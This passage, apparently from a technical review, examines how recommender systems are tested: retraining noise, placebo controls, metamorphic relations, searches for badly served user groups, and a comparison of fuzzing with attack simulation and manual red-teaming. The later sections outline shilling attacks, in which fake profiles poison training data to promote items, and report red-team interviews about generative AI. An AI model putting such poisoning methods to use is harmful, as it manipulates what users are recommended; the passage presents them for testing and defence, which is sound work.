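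Rankings can change a lot when a model is retrained with a different random seed. In *From Benchmarks to the Bench*, the drug-screening models shared only about 2.2 of their top ten molecules from one seed to another. The study also tested whether tied scores were responsible by breaking the ties afresh within a single trained model. The two lists then shared about 9.94 of ten molecules, so nearly all the disagreement came from training.

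### Signs of noise in the published results

With LightFM, Shriver and colleagues measured an average TopOut of 0.0115 after ten random additions and 0.0109 after 100. Both figures mean that 10 or 11 of the 943 users lost their first recommendation, so the number of additions did not seem to matter. With User-User and Item-Item, by contrast, ten times as many additions displaced 10.5 and 11.2 times as many first recommendations, respectively.

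The most likely explanation is that LightFM changes the first recommendation for about ten users whenever it is retrained. This is an inference, because Shriver and colleagues describe no retraining on unchanged data and don't say whether they fixed LightFM's random seed. If it is right, about ten of the 33 users whose first recommendation changed after 100 additions by AMA, the genre-based heuristic, would have seen a change anyway. Retraining would also add the same amount to the results for AMA and for random additions. This would bring their ratio closer to 1, so AMA's true advantage would be larger than the reported factor of 3.2.

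In the same table, ten random additions to FunkSVD displaced one first recommendation in 94,300 lists, so retraining alone can hardly displace more than that. Retraining noise therefore does not explain the most striking result, in which 44% of users lost their first film.

Oh and colleagues' results for LSTM on Foursquare raise a similar doubt, because CASPER's deletion (an RBO of 0.771) disturbed the lists hardly more than a random one (0.780). All seven ways of choosing a deletion scored between 0.771 and 0.788, whereas the scores for LatentCross ranged from 0.666 to 0.963. This too is an inference, but it seems that almost any disturbance would cause most of the movement in LSTM's lists, whichever record it concerned. The 50-item limit may explain why CASPER does little better than a random deletion on LSTM, but not why a random deletion moves the lists so far, since TiSASRec has the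 same limit and scored 0.912.

### What a fixed seed controls

In each run, Oh and colleagues trained one model on the original data and one on the modified data, using the same seed, starting values and settings. They write that without the data change, the two models and their outputs would be identical. They conclude that the instability comes from the data change and not from randomness in training.

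That reply depends on the training being repeatable, which a fixed seed does not guarantee. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Podstawski (2026) reran recommenders that suggest models and datasets on Hugging Face. Repeated runs of one recommender, HCCF, with the same seed gave a recall between 0.1211 and 0.1275, because GPU operations made the runs diverge after a few epochs. For each of four other recommenders, repeated runs agreed to within 0.0008 on every measure. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports that fixing the seed and related settings gave identical results on one machine, but they could not be reproduced on another.

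Even if training is perfectly repeatable, deleting a record can change how the remaining records are processed. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the program may use those numbers differently once a record is missing. Even without shuffling, a deletion can alter every later batch. If twelve records are split in order into batches of four, deleting the first record moves the fifth into the first batch and the ninth into the second, leaving three records in the last.

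| Training data | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Record 2 deleted | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12 |

Records 5 and 9 are unchanged, but they now train the model one batch earlier. If the program shuffles the records, shuffling 172,999 of them can produce a completely different order from shuffling 173,000, even with the same seed. Whether the records move depends on the software. A program that gives each user's whole history its own place in a batch would keep the other users where they were.

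Replacing an item doesn't shift the batches, because the number of records stays the same. On JODIE, a random replacement gave an RBO of 0.941 and a random deletion 0.832, nearly three times as far from 1. Shifted batches could explain the gap, but a deletion also removes one step of training on a user and an item. On LSTM, both scores were 0.780, so shifted batches probably don't explain why that model is so sensitive.

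Training can be sensitive to changes that carry no information. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same seed, but multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the two classifiers gave different predictions for 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for classifiers trained with different seeds. In short training runs, the altered weight had much less effect than a new seed. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect shrank quickly when the disturbances came later.

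If recommenders behave in the same way, deleting a check-in may change the lists mainly by slightly disturbing training. The deletion did cause the lists to change, as Oh and colleagues claim, but changing one weight might have moved them just as far. Because they fix the seed, the unmodified control scores exactly 1 by design, so it doesn't measure how far a meaningless disturbance would move the lists.

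A placebo test could help separate the effect of the data change from that of retraining. The tester would leave the data alone, keep the same seed, multiply one model weight by 1.001 and retrain. If LSTM's RBO on Foursquare again came out near 0.78, the content of the deleted record would have mattered very little. The tester should change the weight at the point in training where the model would first have used the record. Otherwise the test could confuse an influential record with an early one. This is a particular risk with CASPER because it tends to pick early interactions.

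Whether the data change or the retraining is to blame makes no difference to the person who receives the recommendations, since the list depends on an arbitrary detail either way. It matters to the developer, who has to decide whether the modification set returned by the fuzzer is worth examining. If the set had no more effect than a placebo, the developer can learn nothing from it about the ratings it contains.

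### Three repetitions and the reviewers' objections

Two reviewers of the paper by Oh and colleagues leaned towards accepting it and one towards rejecting it. According to the summary of their reviews, they had mixed views on the motivation for this kind of data change and on parts of the analysis. One favourable reviewer found the case for looking at whole lists convincing, and another wanted more real-world applications.

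The critical reviewer argued that the result is hardly surprising, because a change chosen to do damage is bound to do more than a random one. That is a fair point about LatentCross, but on LSTM the chosen change did hardly more damage than a random one. The same reviewer asked for variances and significance tests, and suggested reordering records because that is a more common disturbance than deliberate damage. The published paper leaves reordering to future work. Its main table still gives only averages of three repetitions, although the text mentions that CASPER's scores varied less than those of the other methods.

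The missing variances matter for the gap of 0.009 on LSTM. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for a tool that analyses neural networks, derives the smallest difference between two averages that counts as significant at the 95% level:

smallest difference = t × s × √(2/S),

where S is the number of runs behind each average, s is the standard deviation between runs, and t comes from Student's distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For three runs, t is 2.78 and the threshold is 2.27 times s. The gap on LSTM would therefore be significant only if the standard deviation were below 0.004.

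### Seeds and splits in recommender evaluation

Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) point out in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that the choice of random seed can also meaningfully change accuracy results, yet most recommender studies report a single run without any measure of variance.

*Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) trained two generative recommenders on MovieLens 1M with seven seeds each. The newer one had higher recall every time, by 0.0107 on average, but its lead ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0303 across seeds. A study with a single seed could therefore have reported a negligible improvement or one of more than 10%. According to the paper, two models trained with the same seed number still do not receive the same random draws.

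Podstawski used three seeds and accepted a difference only if it had the same sign in all three. One part of the audit compared 27 pairs of settings before and after repairing faulty data files. The repair reversed the order of ten pairs in every seed and left the order of eight unchanged in every seed. Whether it reversed the order of the other nine depended on the seed.

The split between training and test data is another source of variation. *Time to Split* (2025) found that different ways of splitting the same data can produce considerably different accuracy, and recommends either storing a random split or repeating it with several seeds. *SplitLight* (2026) shuffled only interactions that had the same timestamp, and measured quality fell by up to 9.5% when each user's last interaction was used for testing. The original order of such records may carry information, so shuffling them is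 not a safe placebo. A fuzzing tool should fix the split before it modifies anything. If it deletes a record and then takes the first 90% of each history for training, the boundary may move, and the models trained with and without that record will then be tested on different cases.

The rule for ordering items with equal scores affects accuracy measures as well as lists. In *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026), changing this rule reduced one accuracy measure from 0.85 to 0.17. With a scoring method that rarely produced ties, the same measure moved by only 0.0004. Ordering ties by a permanent item ID is safer, because a rule based on the order of the data file can give a different result after a record is removed.

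### A test with a control

Studies of language-model shopping assistants already use an unmodified control. Before testing the effect of rewording a question, *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated each of 50 prompts 30 times within a day. The products recommended for identical prompts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the set-up. A similarity of 0.55 after rewording would therefore be weak evidence that the rewording had any effect.

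The example below shows the equivalent test for a recommender that needs retraining. The numbers are invented, and the distance is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the top-ten lists, averaged over users.

1. Train five models on the original data with different seeds, and compare every pair. The average distance is 0.30.
2. Generate 100 modification sets, train one model on each with a new seed, and compare it with the five original models. The distances average 0.31, and the worst set scores 0.39.
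3. Take the worst set and discard its score. Train five new models on the original data and five on the data with this set applied, all with fresh seeds.
4. Compare these ten models with each other, and subtract the noise from the distance between the two groups.

| Models compared | Pairs | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original with original | 10 | 0.30 |
| Modified with modified | 10 | 0.32 |
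| Original with modified | 25 | 0.36 |

The instability in excess of the control is

0.36 − (0.30 + 0.32)/2 = 0.05.

Two models trained on the same data share about 8.2 of the ten films they recommend to the average user, and an original and a modified model share about 7.8. The modification therefore changes less than half a film in the average user's list, although a tester who ran only the search would have reported a distance of 0.39.

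A t-test is awkward for judging whether an excess of 0.05 could be due to chance, because the 25 comparisons reuse the same ten models. The tester can instead relabel the models, which requires no further training. If the modification has no effect, each of the 126 ways to divide the ten models into two groups of five is equally likely to give the highest excess. The tester calculates the excess for each division. If the real division gives the highest value, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/126, or 0.8%. With three models per group there are only ten divisions, so even the best possible result has a 10% probability of occurring by chance. Reaching the usual 5% level requires at least four models per group.

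The whole test takes 115 trainings, which is just under four hours on MovieLens 100K at two minutes each. A neighbour-based recommender without random steps needs fewer trainings. If two trainings on unchanged data return identical lists, the control is 0 and one retraining per modification set is enough.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends varying each source of randomness separately. For example, to find out where a large control distance comes from, a tester could hold the starting values fixed and change only the order of the data.

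A very noisy system can hide a real effect. When two models share only 2.2 of ten items, as in the drug-screening study, their distance is already about 0.88, so a data change can add at most 0.12. A small excess is therefore not evidence of stability, and the team should report the control distance as a problem in itself.

### Why the worst case needs a fresh run

The score that singled out the worst set is discarded because it is almost certainly too high. Each score combines the effect of a modification set with random variation in one training run, and keeping the highest score selects for both. Suppose that none of the 100 sets has any effect and their scores are normally distributed around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 100 such scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the search would still return a set with a score of about 0.35. With 1,000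 sets, the score would be about 0.36, so a longer search finds more apparent instability even when the sets have no effect.

Selecting among random seeds can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023) retrained published recommenders with many different seeds. One model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.183 with the seed in its published code. The worst seed gave 0.159 and the best gave 0.250, an apparent improvement of 37% over the published seed without any change to the model or the data.

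The published fuzzing results largely avoid this bias. Shriver and colleagues average over all 100 sets, and CASPER chooses its interaction before any retraining on modified data. The risk arises when a team uses the method as a release test and applies its threshold to each set separately. A set that exceeds the threshold should then count as a failure only if it exceeds it again with fresh seeds. Rerunning the five or ten highest-scoring sets is worthwhile, since the most damaging set may have come second or third by chance in the first run.

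## How can an automated test tell that a recommendation is implausible?

If a modification set exceeds the threshold again with fresh seeds, it has really changed the lists, but the change may be correct. When a user gives ten horror films five stars, horror films should appear on that user's list, and perhaps on the lists of people with similar tastes. The differential oracle measures only how far the lists moved. To judge whether they should have moved, a tester needs to predict how the system should respond to a particular change.

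### Checking one answer against another

Michiels, Verachtert and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework and Toolkit for Testing the Correctness of Recommendation Algorithms*, distinguish tests by how much the tester knows about the right answer. Sometimes the tester knows the full answer, as when a program that sorts the list 2, 3, 1 must return 1, 2, 3. A property-based test checks only some property of the answer, such as that no number in a sorted list is smaller than the one before it, so it also works for a million numbers that nobody has sorted by hand.

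Metamorphic testing compares the answers to two related inputs. Adding 5 to a whole number does not change its remainder on division by 5, so a program that computes this remainder must return the same answer for 8,317 and 8,322. A tester can check this without knowing the remainder. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property that links several inputs to their expected outputs. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues trace the method to a 1998 technical report.

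If a relation must always hold, a single violation proves a fault, and the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold. Violating a relation that only usually holds may be correct behaviour. Shriver and colleagues rely on this weaker kind when they assume that a small edit should have a small effect. Adomavicius and Zhang's test comes closer to a relation that must always hold, because ratings that match the system's own predictions should not change its other predictions.

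### Doubling or shifting every rating

*Metamorphic Robustness Testing for Recommender Systems* (Mao, Yi and Chen, 2020) applied metamorphic testing to recommenders in a case study, and Mao and other colleagues published an empirical study in 2024. One relation from the later study multiplies every rating by a constant, and another adds a constant to every rating. Neither change affects users' preferences, so the lists should stay the same, but whether they do depends on the algorithm.

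Suppose a shop replaces its five-star scale with marks out of ten and doubles all existing ratings. In a user-based recommender with cosine similarity, each product of two ratings becomes four times as large and each row of ratings becomes twice as long. The similarity is then

4 × (sum of products) / (2 × length × 2 × length),

and the fours cancel. All predictions double, so their order stays the same.

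Matrix factorisation is less straightforward. Most versions penalise large numbers in the model to stop it from memorising individual ratings. Training then minimises

Σ (r − p·q)² + c × (Σ|p|² + Σ|q|²),

where r is a known rating, p and q are the lists of numbers for the user and the item, and c sets the strength of the penalty. To fit doubled ratings, the model can multiply every p and q by √2. The squared errors become four times as large but the penalty only doubles, so the penalty has half its former weight and the best solution is a different one. The relation therefore holds only if the tester doubles c as well. A model trained in small steps also needs different step sizes and starting values, and a cap of five stars on predictions has to become ten.

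Adding the same amount to every rating can change the recommendation lists even in a simple system. Suppose Lena gave two films 1 and 2 stars, Milo gave them 2 and 5, and Nora gave them 2 and 3. By cosine similarity, Milo is closer to Lena than Nora is (0.997 against 0.992). If every rating rises by one, Nora becomes closer (0.998 against 0.992), and Lena may get Nora's favourite film instead of Milo's. The code calculates both similarities correctly, but the method is weak because it treats the same tastes differently depending on where the scale starts. A model that first subtracts each user's average rating avoids this, because the average rises by one too.

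The conditions differ for each relation, as the table shows for these two and three others.

| Change to the data | Expected result | When the relation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Double every rating | Same lists | The penalty, caps and other settings follow the new scale |
| Add one to every rating | Same lists | The model works with differences from an average |
| Give users and items new ID numbers | Same lists after translating the IDs back | Ties don't depend on the ID, and starting values move with the user or item |
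| Shuffle the rows of the data file | Same lists | The model ignores order and trains without depending on it |
| Add ratings the system predicted | Same remaining predictions | Exactly for a few simple predictors, roughly for others |

A violation can therefore mean that the software is faulty or that the relation does not apply to it. A tester who has not first worked out when the relation should hold may report a bug in a program that does what its designers intended. In neural models, retraining noise can also cause a violation, so even a necessary relation needs the unmodified control described earlier.

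### A test suite for recommender software

Michiels and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into 24 tests for recommenders that learn from records such as clicks and purchases. Most tests train the algorithm on a small artificial dataset in which part of the right answer is obvious.

In one test, the dataset has 600 users and eight items, split into two halves with no interactions between them. After training, the model must rank every item from a user's own half above every item from the other half. Another test copies some items with all their interactions, and the model must treat each copy as a close neighbour of the original. Two more tests check that a trained model returns the same lists when queried twice, and that training twice with the same seed gives the same lists.

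Another test removes 10% of each user's interactions to create a near-copy of that user, and fails unless every user and the corresponding near-copy receive different lists. This seems to contradict the demand for stability, but a system that sends everybody the same bestsellers would pass any stability test and fail this one. Together, the two kinds of test set upper and lower limits on how much the lists should change, although the lower limit is easy to meet. If the system recommends only items a user has not interacted with, the removed items become eligible for the near-copy's list, and one of them may be enough to make the lists differ.

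The suite also trains several models with different seeds and compares their recall. The standard deviation of recall divided by its mean must be below a limit, which Michiels and colleagues recommend setting between 0.1 and 0.25. Because this test compares only accuracy, the three drug-screening models described earlier would pass easily under the same rule, although their top-ten lists had little in common.

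Michiels and colleagues ran the suite on four Python packages: RecPack (which they wrote), PyLensKit, Surprise and Cornac. All four already had tests that ran most of their code, but the suite still revealed undocumented requirements and some bugs. A test can run a line of code without checking that its result makes sense.

Whether a recommendation is implausible can depend on what the recommender is used for. One item-based algorithm recommended items that people had already chosen. It passed a test requiring this behaviour and failed the opposite test on both datasets and with both similarity functions. Repeating a favourite song is sensible for a music service, but a news site wastes a place on the list when it recommends an article the user has already read.

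### Changing a prompt instead of the training data

A recommender built on a language model can receive a user's history as part of the prompt. A tester can edit the prompt and rerun the model without retraining it. These tests are fast, but they cover less than the fuzzing loop, because editing one user's prompt can't change another user's recommendations.

In *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System*, Khirbat, Castells and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Each prompt listed 20 films with the user's ratings and asked for five recommendations. They multiplied the ratings, added a constant to them, inserted random words such as "banana", or put spaces inside words. They ran each version ten times and compared the results with the lists from one run of the original prompt. As a control, they also repeated the original prompt.

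| Change to the prompt | Kendall's tau | RBO | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Ratings multiplied | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Constant added to ratings | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Random words inserted | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Spaces inserted in words | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

If overlap means the share of the five films that two lists have in common, repeating the prompt kept 4.8 of the original films on average, changing the scale kept 4.1, and putting spaces inside words kept 2.4. Changing the scale therefore replaced less than one more film than repeating the prompt did, though it also rearranged the others.

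How much the results of identical requests vary depends heavily on the prompt. In a preliminary test, Khirbat and colleagues used a prompt that listed every film a user had rated above 3, and the results of two identical requests had an overlap of 0.8146. Multiplying the ratings in the main experiment gave the same figure. Without a control for each type of prompt, a tester could have mistaken ordinary variation for a violated relation.

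Some of the edits also changed more than they should have. In the published example of multiplication, one star out of five becomes two out of ten, but the prompt describes the new scale as running from 1 to 10, so the worst possible mark becomes the second worst. The example with random words puts fruit inside film titles but also adds an instruction to omit explanations. And the original prompt describes a film rated one out of five as one the user "likes". These flaws don't account for the results for shifted ratings, where the prompt states the new limits correctly, but they show that a supposedly neutral edit can easily carry information.

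#### Consistent preferences

Economists and philosophers have long studied what makes choices consistent, and their rules can serve as metamorphic relations. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested four of these rules on four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini), using scenarios based on MovieLens 100K.

| Rule | Example of a violation | Violation rate |
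|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Prefers Alien to Brazil, Brazil to Casablanca, and Casablanca to Alien | 5–13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Prefers Alien to Brazil, but reverses this when Casablanca joins the options | 30–59% |
| Sen's contraction consistency (α) | Picks Alien from four films, but not from a smaller set that still includes it | 37–65% |
| Sen's expansion consistency (β) | Picks both Alien and Brazil from a short list, but only one of them from a longer list | 4–6% |

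A system that picked the winner of each pair by tossing a coin would produce a circular preference among three films in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. It would reverse an earlier preference between two films half the time. Compared with this rough baseline, the models are fairly consistent when they compare films in pairs, but some are no more consistent than random choice when the set of options changes. The exact comparison depends on how the test counts violations.

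The high rates are not necessarily all faults. Independence of irrelevant alternatives suits a system that scores each film separately, but a system designed to offer variety may reasonably violate it. Once Aliens is on the list, Alien adds less variety, so Brazil may deserve to move ahead of Alien. A tester should require this independence only when the system is meant to rank films one by one.

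#### Shuffling the candidates

If a program presents options in a random order, that order should not affect how they are ranked. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, the re-sorting study mentioned earlier, tested this on two commercial systems, TypeSafe Jev and OpenAI Decisions. Each system received sets of 20 films in three different orders, and each set included one film that the user had later chosen. In the control, repeating the same order gave stable rankings.

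The earlier rates, 26.8% for Jev and 34.9% for Decisions, measure how often that film made the top ten in one order of a pair but not in the other. The share of users affected is one and a half times as high, because when a film makes the top ten in some of the three orders but not all, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. Combining this share with the number of users for whom the film made the top ten at least once gives approximate figures for the 954 people in the test.

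| System | In the top ten in every order | In some orders only | In none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Decisions | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| Random sorting | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |

For a system that ignores the order completely, the share in some orders only would be 0%. Jev is about halfway between 0% and the share for random sorting, and Decisions is about 70% of the way. With 200 candidates, the rates for pairs fell to 4.8% and 7.5%, but this doesn't indicate greater stability, because the right film seldom reached the top ten in any order and so had fewer chances to drop out. Among users for whom it reached the top ten at least once, the accuracy score still changed about as much as with 20 candidates.

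This relation would not hold if the candidates arrived in the order of an earlier model's scores, because that order would contain useful information that a good system might use.

#### Changing who is asking

Fairness tests often use a relation in which only a personal characteristic changes. In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026), Sah, Lian and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, for 25 films or songs for a fan of a particular director or artist. They then described the fan by one of eight attributes, such as religion, nationality or gender, and measured how similar each resulting list was to the list for a fan with no description. They measured unfairness as the highest similarity minus the lowest.

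For films, the gap measured by Jaccard similarity was 0.26 between religions and 0.15 between continents, but only about 0.03 for age and for gender. Sah and colleagues set the model to give its most likely answer each time, which limits random variation. They report that the disparities persisted when they introduced typing errors or used another language.

The gap can be zero even when groups receive different films. Suppose two groups' lists each replace five of the 25 films on the neutral list, with no overlap in the films they drop or add. Both lists have a similarity of 0.67 to the neutral list, so the gap is 0, although they share only 15 films. Comparing the groups' lists directly would detect this difference.

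Whether the lists should match depends partly on policy. A person who mentions a religion may want the system to take it into account, or may only be mentioning it in passing. The relation works as a strict test only after someone has decided which characteristics the system must ignore.

### Searching for the worst-served users

Recommendations can look plausible on average even when one group of users consistently gets poor ones. Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) present *RGRecSys*, a toolkit that compares accuracy across groups and after various changes to the data. They demonstrated it on MovieLens 100K with ten models, five of which use personal details such as age.

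All the models were less accurate for women than for men. In a second test, the researchers raised the share of women among the test users from about 26% to 50%, and accuracy fell for every model. The second result adds little to the first. If men have an average score of m and women a lower average of f, the larger share of women reduces the overall average by about 0.24 × (m − f) without any change to individual users' recommendations.

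Other tests in the toolkit alter the data. One changes each test user's age by up to 10%, without retraining, to imitate errors in a profile. Another replaces 10% of the training ratings with random values, and a third removes 25% of each user's interactions; both require retraining. The random ratings reduced the accuracy of all five models tested. They amount to about 8,000 changes on this dataset, whereas Shriver and colleagues displaced 44% of first recommendations with ten additions. Ovaisi and colleagues warn that their few trials on one dataset can't support strong conclusions about the models.

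RGRecSys requires the tester to name the group, but poor service may affect people with a combination of characteristics that nobody thought to examine, such as young women in one occupation. *FairRec* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) searches for such groups automatically. It defines unfairness as the largest difference in average score between any two groups, where the score can measure accuracy, variety or how well the popularity of the recommendations suits the user.

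The search treats each group as a point. Men aged 30 who work as doctors might be (0, 30, 9), where the numbers stand for gender, age and occupation. FairRec starts two swarms of points, one looking for the best-served group and the other for the worst-served. It places them where real users are, since many combinations describe nobody. At each step, a point moves by

random nudge + 2r₁ × (own best − position) + 2r₂ × (overall best − position),

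where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each point is thus drawn towards the most extreme group it has found and towards the most extreme one found so far by the search. The method suits age better than occupation, because ages 30 and 31 are similar while occupations 8 and 9 may have nothing in common.

Guo and colleagues compared FairRec with an exhaustive search. The table gives their results for Wide&Deep, a model that Google has used to recommend apps. The gap is the difference in mean reciprocal rank between the best-served and worst-served groups.

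| Dataset | Users | Possible groups | Gap, exhaustive | Gap, FairRec | Minutes, exhaustive | Minutes, FairRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 294 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Black Friday (purchases) | 5,889 | 8,820 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Amazon (electronics) | 175,878 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 21 | 13 |
| LFM360K (music) | 260,000 | 53,058 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 271 | 35 |

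Across all models and scores, FairRec found about 95% of the gap that the exhaustive search found. The time saved matters for the music data, where FairRec took 35 minutes instead of four and a half hours. On MovieLens, there is little reason to use it instead of checking every group.

Chance may explain much of the largest gaps. The Black Friday dataset has more possible groups than users. Guo and colleagues exclude groups below 0.001% of the population, which would exclude no groups there. Even if they meant a fraction of 0.001, groups of six people would count. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and that a hundred groups of six are actually equally well served. Each group's average then has a standard error of 0.16, and the best and worst averages would typically differ by about five standard errors, or 0.8, which is as large as the gap in the table. A team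 that finds a badly served group should measure it again on new interactions before changing the system, for the same reason that it should rerun the worst modification set with fresh seeds.

The same search could help interpret a fuzzing result. After applying a modification set, a tester could replace the accuracy score with the distance between each user's old and new lists, then look for the group whose lists changed the most. CASPER's deletion had its largest effect on users with poor predictions, but the researchers had defined that group in advance.

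### Fuzzing or a better rule?

Fuzzing requires a tool that generates many inputs, and a metamorphic relation can judge the outputs however those inputs were chosen. According to *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019), the simplest form of metamorphic testing picks the details of each change at random. A tool that does this thousands of times is fuzzing with a metamorphic relation as its oracle.

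Few of these studies use fuzzing in the strict sense. Michiels and colleagues run fixed tests on small random datasets, so they mainly contribute better rules. Khirbat and colleagues apply four fixed types of edit, and Sah and colleagues work through a list of descriptions. Shuffling candidates generates random inputs, but three orders per user is a very small sample. RGRecSys changes data at random, which is close to fuzzing, but it checks for a drop in accuracy and has no rule for identifying an implausible list. FairRec uses the result of each step to choose the next, which influence-guided fuzzing does not do. However, it searches through groups of users and does not change the recommender's input, so it is not strictly fuzzing either.

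A tester could add a relation to the loop of Shriver and colleagues by training two models for each modification set, one on the modified data and one on the same data with every rating doubled. If the settings are adjusted and the training noise is controlled, the two models' lists should match, however far both have moved from the original. This doubles the number of retrainings, but it can reveal faults that neither method would find alone. Suppose the software gives any film without ratings a default score of 3, which is average on a five-star scale but poor on a scale of ten. Doubling the ratings doesn't expose this fault as long as every film has at least one rating. Once a random removal deletes a film's only rating, the film ranks lower in the doubled version than in the other. The tester might never have found this bug from the size of the change alone.

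## How does fuzzing compare with attack simulation and manual red-teaming?

Influence-guided fuzzing looks for any small data change that disturbs many recommendation lists, regardless of who gains or loses. In an attack simulation, testers play an opponent who wants to move particular items up or down the rankings. In manual red-teaming, people probe a system for failures, guided by their own judgement of what could go wrong. Nobody appears to have published a study that runs all three on the same recommender, so the comparison below rests on how each method works, not on measurements.

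### Attack simulation

Shriver and colleagues note that, before the fuzzing study, researchers commonly tested how robust recommenders were by attacking them. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes producers who lie to a recommender so that it recommends their products more often than competitors' products. This attack, called shilling or profile injection, is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting training data to make a model behave as the attacker wants. Attackers usually use new accounts because almost anyone can open one, whereas only the operator can edit other users' entries. To simulate an attack, a tester adds fake profiles to a copy of the data, retrains the system and measures how far the target item has moved.

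Attack simulations change far more data than fuzzing does. Shriver and colleagues report that Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 users, with 3,404 ratings each, to a dataset of almost a million ratings, an increase of 8% to 34%. The largest modification sets in the fuzzing study changed 0.1% of the data, so even the smallest of these attacks was about 85 times as large relative to its dataset. One reason is that a new account has no ratings, so an attacker has to supply many, whereas a fuzzer can edit the records of established users, who already influence other people's lists.

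A failure found by fuzzing doesn't show that an outsider could cause it, because fuzzing can make changes that an outsider can't, such as deleting a stranger's ratings. A system that withstands a simulated attack by a hundred fake accounts may still be sensitive to changes in ten well-chosen ratings.

The two methods can also give opposite results for the same retraining. Suppose a simulated attack puts one film in tenth place on the lists of 500 of the 943 MovieLens users. The attack has succeeded with 53% of users, but TopOut is 0 because nobody's first film has left the list, and the average Jaccard distance is only about 0.10. The reverse happened in Betello's experiments, where fake users changed many recommendations without noticeably promoting the items they favoured.

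Fuzzing doesn't clearly fit the categories used in surveys of the field. Zhang and colleagues divide robustness into resistance to malicious attacks and to natural noise. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) makes a similar division and counts sparse and unbalanced data among the non-malicious problems. A fuzzer's changes are not attacks, because they aren't designed to benefit anyone, but a guided search finds far more damaging changes than ordinary noise would usually produce. The results are therefore little guide to how often such failures would occur in practice. For an attack, a tester can at least consider who would benefit and what resources they would need.

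Attack simulations are easy to repeat. *Towards Robust Recommendation* comes with a software library for evaluating resistance to attacks, and a team can use such a library to run the same simulations on every release. However, the tester has to choose which items to target, because testing all of them would take a long time. Promoting and then demoting each of the 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K would take 3,364 retrainings. At two minutes each, that is nearly five days on one machine for only one type and size of attack.

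### Manual red-teaming

The name "red-teaming" comes from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, according to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They regard red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team asks what it has done, or failed to do, that could make the system fail under real conditions. They think it should start when the system is first proposed and continue until it is retired, and that it goes deeper than technical methods such as fuzzing. For instance, a red team at a film service could question whether predicted ratings are a good basis for recommendations, whereas fuzzing is done on the assumption that they are.

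Most evidence about how red teams work comes from generative AI, where testers prompt a chatbot or image generator and look for harmful output. Recommenders that rank items from past behaviour take no prompts, so the findings may not fully apply to them.

#### Where the hypotheses come from

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. A team typically forms hypotheses about what could go wrong, designs a strategy for each, tries to provoke the failure, and proposes remedies.

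University researchers tended to draw their hypotheses from expertise and published work. In companies, hypotheses came from developers' hints, conversations with clients, unusually aggressive users or a manager's checklist. One outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat any of them. Such a list makes the work easy to divide and check, but a team using it is unlikely to find harms that involve none of the words.

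Employers also influenced what the teams found. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after the software had taken shape, when fixing a serious problem would be expensive. One said his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the team should let the defenders win. Another team broke into a weather-prediction product through a back door and paused its sensors, and managers eventually ordered the team to stop attacking. A third team was told to use its imagination and avoid any strategy already documented online, on the grounds that engineers would have fixed those problems. That approach may find new faults, but it works poorly for testing successive releases because old faults can return.

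The interviewees were recruited partly through one another, and more than half had less than a year's experience, so their accounts show that these pressures exist but not how common they are. Fuzzing is open to similar pressure, because a manager who wants a release to pass can raise the threshold or cut the number of modification sets. Unlike a manager's hint, which leaves no record, these changes appear in the settings, where a colleague can see them.

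#### How instructions change the result

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some instructions told testers little more than to make the system behave badly, while others named a single risk and defined it in detail.

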